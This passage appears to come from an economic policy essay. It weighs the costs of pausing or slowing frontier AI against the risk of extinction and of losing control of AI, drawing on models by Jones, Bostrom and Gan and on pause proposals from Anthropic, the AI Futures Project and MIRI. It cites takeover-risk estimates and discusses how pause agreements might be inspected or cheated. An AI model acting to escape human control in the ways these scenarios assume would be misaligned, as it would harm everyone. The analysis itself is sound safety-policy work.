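AI could easily add more danger than the faster progress removes. In the simulation, a ten-year jump in progress justifies at most about a 1.1 percent extra risk of extinction. If AI brought that jump but had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, as many researchers in the survey believed, humanity would be less likely to survive than without AI.

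Another weakness of the model is that it assumes someone chooses sensible safety measures for the whole world. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, a commenter quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who objects that the model treats safety policy as one collective decision. Rival countries may each skimp on safety even when all would be better off if none did. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy can reverse their result, but consider this the exception. It may be the norm for AI, where companies say they can't slow down alone.

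### Does anyone know the numbers?

Jones calls the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up." Yet with logarithmic utility, raising the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best choice from using AI for 40 years to never turning it on. Other risk estimates differ by much more. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in an example of development at full speed.

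The effect of spending is just as uncertain. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. In Gan's model, the regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent a month without delaying AI by more than a year. It can do both only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the main scenario assumes, and no regulator can yet know whether it is.

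Jones's second model calculates the level of risk at which AI stops being worthwhile, so it doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. Readers can compare that level with their own estimate, which helps when the two are far apart. Someone who thinks the risk is 75 percent should reject the gamble in nearly every case in Jones's table, and someone who thinks it is one in a million should accept it in all of them. For someone who thinks the risk is between 1 and 20 percent, the answer depends on γ and on how much longer AI would help people live.

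In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that such probabilities can't be calculated the way an insurer calculates fire risk. But he argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would leave governments with no disciplined way to consider a loss of this size. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust any single result.

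The dollar value of a life is also uncertain for risks this large, because economists estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance of death, but hardly anyone could pay that much.

The utility function partly avoids this problem. With γ at 2, a person would give up 5.7 percent of consumption for life to avoid a 1 percent risk of immediate death, close to the 6 percent that simple multiplication gives. The person would give up 38 percent instead of 60 to avoid a 10 percent risk, and 75 percent instead of an impossible 300 to avoid a 50 percent risk. Simple multiplication is therefore reasonable for the one-year delays in the table above, where the changes in risk are below 2 points. For large risks, the result depends on the shape of the function, which researchers cannot test by offering people real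 risks of that size.

### Who would take the gamble?

Rich and poor people would also accept different levels of risk, which an average hides. With γ at 2, a person with average American consumption would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 percent. A restraint that suits Americans could therefore be too strict for people in poor countries, who face the same catastrophe but have more to gain from growth.

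People may also want to stop AI because they expect to lose their income to it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that can pay to halt AI development. If they can't insure themselves against being replaced, and dislike risk enough, they choose to halt it even when it would make society as a whole richer. If they could insure themselves fully, they would let it continue as long as halting it had some cost. Governments could therefore weaken this reason for restraint by sharing the gains, but sharing wouldn't protect anyone from extinction.

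### When growth and danger come together

AI that could raise growth to 10 percent would have to be far more capable than today's, and Jones thinks such AI is the most likely to be dangerous. Combining a high growth forecast with an average estimate of the risk therefore makes the gamble look better than it is.

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or powerful. Weak AI adds little to growth and poses no risk of extinction. Powerful AI brings 10 percent growth and an 8 percent risk of extinction. The average risk is 4 percent, below the 4.9 percent that Jones's model allows for 10 percent growth when γ is 2. But people get that growth only if AI is powerful, and in that case the risk is 8 percent, which is above the model's limit.

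Low growth forecasts can mislead in the same way. If AI proves weak, restraining it costs little but also prevents little harm. A rule that took effect only once AI passed certain tests of ability would barely reduce growth if AI stayed weak. It would reduce growth a great deal if AI became powerful, but that is when the danger would be greatest. The rule would work only if the tests could detect dangerous abilities before anyone lost control of the AI.

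## Does delay also cost lives?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure most of the diseases that kill them, delaying it would mean more deaths as well as less output. A year's deaths amount to more than half of annual world GDP if each life is valued at $1 million, the figure used earlier for deaths that more nuclear power could have prevented.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient can have a risky operation now, or wait for a safer one and perhaps die first. Bostrom uses a model to calculate how long to wait.

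### Eight months or eight years

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Bostrom counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

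If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40.

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait cuts it to 18 percent, so the chance of success rises from 80 percent to 82, an improvement of one part in forty. But in the model one person in forty dies each year, so the gain and the loss almost cancel out. In later years the risk falls by less, and waiting no longer pays. The exact answer comes from a formula:

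best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk (0.2) and r is the continuous rate at which it falls (0.105, equivalent to 10 percent a year). The death rates before and after launch are m₀ (0.025) and m₁ (0.0007). The best delay is 8.1 months.

The exact launch date makes little difference. Launching at once gives an average of 1,120 more years of life. Waiting eight months adds less than one year, and waiting five years subtracts 26 years, or about 2 percent. Because these differences are so small, modest changes in the assumptions change the best launch date by a lot.

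| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 8.1 months |
| Starting risk of 5% | None |
| Starting risk of 50% | 9.4 years |
| Risk falls by only 1% a year | None |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years |
| Future years of life discounted at 3% | 2.6 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | None |
| Both of these, and each extra year of life matters less | 1.1 years |
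| 1% of people die each year, instead of 2.5% | 8.6 years |

All the rows except the last come from Bostrom's paper. The last row corrects a simplification, an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, that makes short delays look deadlier than they are. At that rate about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come near the end of that time and are not spread evenly over it. The true rate is about 0.75 percent, and the last row uses 1 percent because today's population would get older during the wait. With that change, the best delay rises from eight months to more than eight years.

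### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is ready now and carries a 20 percent risk. During a pause, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk. If the system is five years away and developers could build it sooner, they should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," as Bostrom puts it, hurrying to finish the system and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

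This advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose as illustrations. It also requires developers to stop just when their system has become most valuable. Bostrom would prefer the leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, less than the 1.3 years the scenario requires.

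### If future people count

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The galaxies around ours could support some 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose at most about 1 percent of that future, while extinction would lose all of it.

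In the 20 percent example, someone who counted future people equally and expected humanity to last a billion years would wait about 160 years for the risk to fall. If other dangers, such as nuclear war, added a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until superintelligence removed them, the best wait would be about 29 years.

The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom had already written that someone who cares mainly about existing people should emphasize speed more, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit.

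Most people probably hold a view in between. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the 20 percent example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and still expect to live another thousand years. The risk at launch would be about 6 percent.

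### Whose lives, and whose decision?

Critics in that discussion objected most strongly to the choice to count only existing people. One pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Another, Jan Kulveit, argued that even existing people want things that aren't in the model, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

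Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole of morality but thinks it deserves some weight and is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who will live centuries from now. Another defender cited a survey in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This is fair evidence that most people don't give future generations equal weight. But in the reader's calculation, they would have to give up only a tenth of a greatly extended life, so Bostrom's short delays depend on people caring very little about the future.

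Bostrom also notes that the risk in his model can represent the share of humanity that dies. One commenter therefore imagined killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise slightly, yet almost everyone would call this monstrous. Bostrom answered that the 97 percent threshold describes only the effect on life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance.

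Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That would be a high bar, but without it a few companies would be choosing for everyone.

A majority vote wouldn't remove the conflict, because people face different risks. An 85-year-old may have a 1 in 10 chance of dying within a year, so waiting a year to cut the AI risk from 20 percent to 18 would leave them worse off. A healthy 30-year-old, whose chance of dying is nearer 1 in 1,000, would gain a lot from the same wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

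### Would people live much longer?

Nobody has shown that medicine can stop ageing, with or without superintelligence. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years of life, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. In the timing example, the best delay would lengthen from eight months to almost eleven years.

However, scepticism has to be strong to matter this much. Suppose superintelligence has a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, and otherwise brings the 20 extra years. The best delay is only 2.6 years, because the small chance of a very long life still accounts for most of the average. Once Jones included longer lives, they dominated those results too.

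Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If it went only to a few thousand billionaires, average life expectancy would barely change, and almost nobody would have reason to accept the gamble.

### What present AI could do for medicine

Bostrom accepts that medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would make waiting less deadly. He writes that it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years. Those fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years does today.

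But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, as one commenter complained, and he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly. New treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach patients around the world. The same obstacles could slow treatments that superintelligence discovers, yet in his model the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. That assumption has little effect on timing. If the longer lives arrived ten years after launch, the best delay in the example would rise from eight months to nine.

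A new drug usually takes ten to fifteen years from early research to approval, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. AI has sped up the early stages most. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used it to find a target for a disease that scars the lungs and to design a drug, rentosertib. Choosing a molecule often takes several years, and the company did it in about 18 months. But the project began around 2019, volunteers first took the drug in 2021, and the results of a trial with 71 patients did not come out until 2025. The drug must still succeed in a larger trial before regulators can approve it.

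Even an AI that designed the molecule in a day would have saved only those 18 months. Predicting which drugs will fail in trials could save far more time and money. Trials can also go faster when governments pay for them and accept more financial risk, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. But a trial of a treatment for ageing may need many years to show that people live longer, whereas a vaccine trial can end once enough participants have caught the disease.

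A one-year pause on training stronger models would therefore have little effect on patients at first. If trials and approval take seven years, then when the pause begins, companies will already have designed nearly every drug that regulators will approve in the next seven years. After that, drugs that depended on better models would arrive up to a year late. Long trials postpone this loss but don't reduce it. The loss would be smaller if researchers already had more promising drugs than they could afford to test, because they could spend the year testing those.

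Suppose better AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths each year, and existing models could achieve half of that. Postponing the other half by a year would result in about 3 million more deaths. At $1 million per life, that loss is $3 trillion, or a little under 3 percent of one year's world GDP. The deaths would equal about 0.04 percent of the people alive today. If we count every death equally, the pause would save lives overall if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. If better AI would prevent all 62 million annual deaths, and the pause delayed that by a year, it would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 points. In Bostrom's example, a year of safety research cuts the risk by 2 points.

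### When a pause goes wrong

These figures assume that researchers use the pause well. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, which would move AI work away from public oversight. Development might shift to countries that care less about safety. If chips and training methods kept improving, companies could make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one.

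One commenter replied that most of these objections describe a failed pause, and that a proper one would cover every country and also stop progress in chips and training methods. That answers several of them, but such a pause would sacrifice more, since better chips have many other uses. It would also require stronger enforcement, which Bostrom fears could lead towards totalitarian control. The commenter pointed out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian.

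A temporary pause could also become permanent. The officials in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and each new group could have its own reasons for delay. The commenter expected governments to lift the pause once the world agreed that AI was safe or agreed to take the risk. Without that agreement, a pause with no fixed end could last for decades, and people who could have lived longer would die in the meantime.

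## Can AI be restrained at low cost?

Chemists made it cheap to give up CFCs by finding other coolants that kept food just as cold. A substitute for frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, would have to do the work people want from them without the danger. No substitute available today does all of that work, but partial ones exist, and the cost of restraining AI depends heavily on how good they are.

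### Partial substitutes

The easiest option is to keep using existing models. Semafor argues that these could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, as long as companies kept building data centres to run them. By the earlier calculation, models frozen in mid-2026 could still deliver over a third of the productivity gain expected by 2030. People would go without the rest while the freeze lasted, including any cure that only a stronger model could find. The old models would also slowly go out of date, because their training doesn't cover later laws, research or software.

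Specialised systems, such as software that drives a car, could keep improving without becoming more capable in general. They would preserve some valuable uses of AI, but not its ability to take over a whole job. RAND, an American research institute, simulated one economy in which AI only assists workers and another in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the economy with full replacement, with a median difference of 2.6 points. If the economy with assistants grew by 2 percent a year, after ten years it would be 31 percent smaller than the one with replacement, or 22 percent smaller using the median.

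RAND assumed that the replacement AI would be safe and work as intended, so its figures are an upper bound. They are only a rough guide to specialised systems, because an assistant can be a general chatbot.

A safer AI design with the same uses would be a true equivalent of the new coolants, because its only cost would be development. Nobody has shown that such a design is possible for the most capable systems. When DuPont accepted limits on CFCs, it had already identified several replacements and knew roughly what they would cost. AI developers don't yet know how to make a superintelligent system reliably safe, and they disagree about how long it will take to find out. This disagreement is behind much of the argument over how long to restrain AI.

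### What the main proposals would stop

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation based on five principles. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general.

Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The wait wouldn't in itself stop the company from selling the model.

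Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

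In the earlier example of 5 percent growth, delaying the whole boom by 126 days would cost about 11 percent of one year's US GDP, or $3.3 trillion. This estimate does not account for the continued use of existing models.

Critics object that the proposal would improve safety too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped pacing might gain a year or two for safety work, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait would gain far less. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14 days to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January.

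The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI for much longer. In *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

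Plan A projects continued growth under its limits. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement, world GDP would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 percent a year, and would grow even more without the limits. That is far above any economist's forecast in the earlier sections, so it is a poor basis for policy. But if it were even roughly right, the growth lost to the limits would have added little to people's wellbeing. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone with 200 times today's consumption already scores 6.995 out of a possible 7.

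*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop much more. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for anything above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Developers could still train smaller models with the best methods known when the halt began, and these might be much more capable than models of the same size from 2025.

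Governments would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because better methods would let developers do more within the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt safe, specialised work such as developing self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades. MIRI's researchers accept that the halt would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think even a 10 percent risk of extinction justifies it.

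### Learn first, then catch up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how a company could greatly reduce the danger of people permanently losing control of AI while giving up only a small share of its services over five years. The model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when AI outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, which makes AI stronger, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers. The chance of permanently losing control is then 75 percent, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

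A regulator promises to cap the risk in any month, here at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises not to delay any stage of development by more than a year, which is how long a rival would need to catch up.

Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Without that knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so six would take about 17 of the 30 months available. But the company also needs some of that computing power to develop the models, and training a stronger model adds its own danger, which requires about one more halving.

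Gan's solution is the plan outlined earlier. It starts with a year of safety research alone. Development then follows its original path a year late, with 87.5 percent of the computing power still going to safety.

How well this works depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan set the main value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. The table scales that value to 1, and at 0.69 the plan only just meets both promises.

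| | Full speed | Year of learning, weaker research | Year of learning | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Months without service to customers | 0 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Service value lost over two years | – | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Service value lost over five years | – | 13% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 2% | 8% |

The cheapest plan needs only 7.5 months of learning. The company then puts 21 percent of its computing power into capability research, 40 percent into safety and 39 percent into serving customers. The plan leaves more risk than a full year of learning does, because the company does only as much safety research as the ceiling requires.

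The five-year losses look small mainly because AI services grow quickly in the model. The first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year total, so customers could lose all AI services in those years and still be 87 percent as well off over the five. Turning off every chatbot for 30 months would be harsher than MIRI's halt, which lets people keep using them. AI companies would also need outside funding while they had no customers. Gan counts the value of the lost services but not bankruptcies, defaults or the disruption to businesses that had come to rely on AI.

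*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a gentler option, in which computing power is moved from customers to safety research, most of it early, while capability research continues as before. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, the risk falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. That is a large reduction for the amount of service lost, but few people would call a 51 percent risk safe.

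Taking the computing power from capability research instead would delay better models. Gan finds that this can still be cheaper for customers if research chips can't easily switch to serving customers once the final model is finished.

### Judgements, not measurements

The 75 percent risk is a judgement, not a measurement. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as do the 18 months of development and the year a rival would need. Gan says the results show what these judgements imply, and notes that others put the risk much lower. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100.

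The plan would achieve less if the starting risk were lower, but it would cost just as much. If every danger in the model shrank so that full speed carried a 10 percent risk, the year of learning with weaker research would cut the risk to about 0.6 percent, a drop of about 9 points instead of 67. That drop would still be many times the 0.3 points needed to justify a one-year delay when AI raises growth to 5 percent.

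The productivity of safety research matters more. If it is below 0.57, no plan can fulfill both promises, and between 0.57 and 0.69 Gan can't say whether one exists. The calculation also assumes that lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones. If half of those lessons stop applying along the way, the year of learning no longer works even at the main productivity value.

Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research achieves nothing, because each risky model stays in use longer. One rule Gan tests makes researchers use older models to develop new ones, much as Amodei's wait would, but with a lag of 21 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the risk by 16.8 points. It slows development most near the end, when the models in use are the most dangerous.

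Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the effect of that rule ranged from raising the risk by 12 points to cutting it by 36. A one-year pause near the start, with the spare computing power going to safety, cut the risk by 21 to 68 points. Amodei's wait is much shorter than 21 months, so any harm should be smaller too. But two restraints that cause the same delay can have very different effects on safety.

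### If a rival keeps going

When only one country stops, it gives up the growth and may get little safety in return. Gan models a rival that is six months behind and makes 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival has less and less to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

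A rule that makes the leading country's own AI safer can still make the world less safe. In Gan's model, this happens when the leader is under a monthly ceiling on danger and its rival keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, which lets the rival catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous.

MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else might catch up after a couple of years.

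Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes this in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, as a signal to China, and then try hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

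This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a pause means surrender, but only if negotiators work fast. By Gan's figures, the United States would have about a year at most before China caught up, and possibly less than five months. If the talks failed, Americans would have lost some growth and much of their lead, although any safety research done during the pause would still be useful.

### Enforcement and growing computing power

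An agreement would solve the problem of rivals only if each country could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan notes that this gets harder during a pause if countries keep adding chips. The paused models stay the same, but the later a country secretly restarts development, the more computing power it has and the faster it can catch up. A rival that would need twelve months to catch up at the start of the pause would need only 5.7 months after two years.

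With less time to respond, each country has to watch the other more closely, which costs more. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of inspection once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months.

| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
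| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan's figures for each country's gains and the cost of inspection are assumptions, so the table can't show that Plan A would fail. But it suggests the plan would need much cheaper inspection, a much faster response to cheating, or limits on new chips.

Limiting the supply of chips would also raise the cost of restraint. After a year of safety research, a company can catch up using a smaller share of its computing power only because that power has quadrupled. If governments had frozen the chip supply, capability research would again need half of the company's computing power, leaving less for safety and customers. But if unused chips piled up during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, a risk that worries both Bostrom and the AI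 Futures Project.

The inspections themselves need not be expensive. If they added 1 percent to the $840 billion a year that companies spend on American data centres, they would cost $8.4 billion a year, or about 0.025 percent of GDP. That is close to what the National Academies expected a full CFC phase-out to cost each year.

The restrictions that make inspection possible could cost much more. MIRI's researchers would require any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Many universities and ordinary businesses would have to move their computers or do without them. Governments would also have to track the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the banned research. Gan's calculation leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

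*The Closing Window* points out that waiting until AI is more dangerous would make enforcement harder still, because governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run a dangerous model. MIRI's researchers give this as a reason to set strict limits early. But nobody knows which models will turn out to be dangerous, so early limits would probably block some harmless ones.

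### When would the rules end?

The American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than fifty years, although engineers now know how to keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground. A restraint on AI could also outlast its purpose, and it would cost far more each year than the flight ban.

MIRI's researchers suggest ending the halt when scientists agree that they have methods for making superintelligence safe, have been solving related problems for years, and can prevent criminals from misusing the technology. They also want a single, internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or on how much power AI gives to a few people. No government has fully solved either problem, so a halt with those conditions might never end.

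Plan A has a target date, which helps companies and investors plan. But the date could arrive before the safety research is finished, and governments would then have to choose between extending the pause and ending it despite the risk. MIRI's researchers argue for preparing for a long halt because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and leaders could always end the halt early. By then, however, many officials and inspectors would owe their jobs to the halt and might resist ending it. Governments could reduce this danger by making the rules expire unless each country reviewed the evidence and voted to renew them.

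An agreement could also end too soon. MIRI's researchers accept that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the halt and build superintelligence themselves. People would then have given up years of growth and still face much of the original danger.

### Months or decades

A halt lasting decades and a wait of a few months differ greatly in what they cost and how much risk they remove. The table extends the earlier calculation for 5 percent growth to delays of different lengths. The last column assumes that AI initially poses a 10 percent risk of extinction and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

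| Length of delay | Present value of lost output | Share of one year's GDP | Fall in risk needed (points) | Fall in risk achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 days | $3.3 trillion | 11% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | $9.5 trillion | 32% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | $47 trillion | 156% | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 years | $91 trillion | 305% | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| 20 years | $174 trillion | 581% | 5.1 | 8.8 |

Every delay in the table is better than none, but the later years of delay are worth less than the early ones. Extending the delay from ten years to twenty costs another $83 trillion. To justify that cost, the risk would have to fall by a further 2.4 percentage points, but it falls by only 2.3. If the starting risk were 5 percent, the twenty-year delay would be worse than no delay, while the 126-day delay would still be worthwhile.

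Supporters of a long halt can fairly object that these cost estimates are too high, because people would keep using existing models. If that preserved a third of the benefit, the twenty-year delay would cost about $116 trillion and need a fall of only 3.4 points. Counting future generations would also justify a longer wait. Supporters can also object to the last column, because if safety researchers needed fifteen years to make any real progress, a five-year pause would achieve almost nothing and a twenty-year one might achieve a great deal.

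Deaths that better AI could have prevented count against a delay. On the earlier estimates, to be worthwhile, a twenty-year delay would have to lower the risk by a further 0.8 percentage points if better AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths and existing models could achieve half of that. If better AI would prevent all deaths, the further reduction would have to be 15 points, which is more than the entire 10 percent risk. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing soon could therefore support a wait of months and still reject a halt of decades.

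Governments don't have to decide at the start how long a halt will last. MIRI's researchers suggest beginning with transparency and measures that build trust between countries, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Counting chips and testing inspection methods would barely reduce economic growth, and would make a longer halt easier to enforce if the evidence later justified one.
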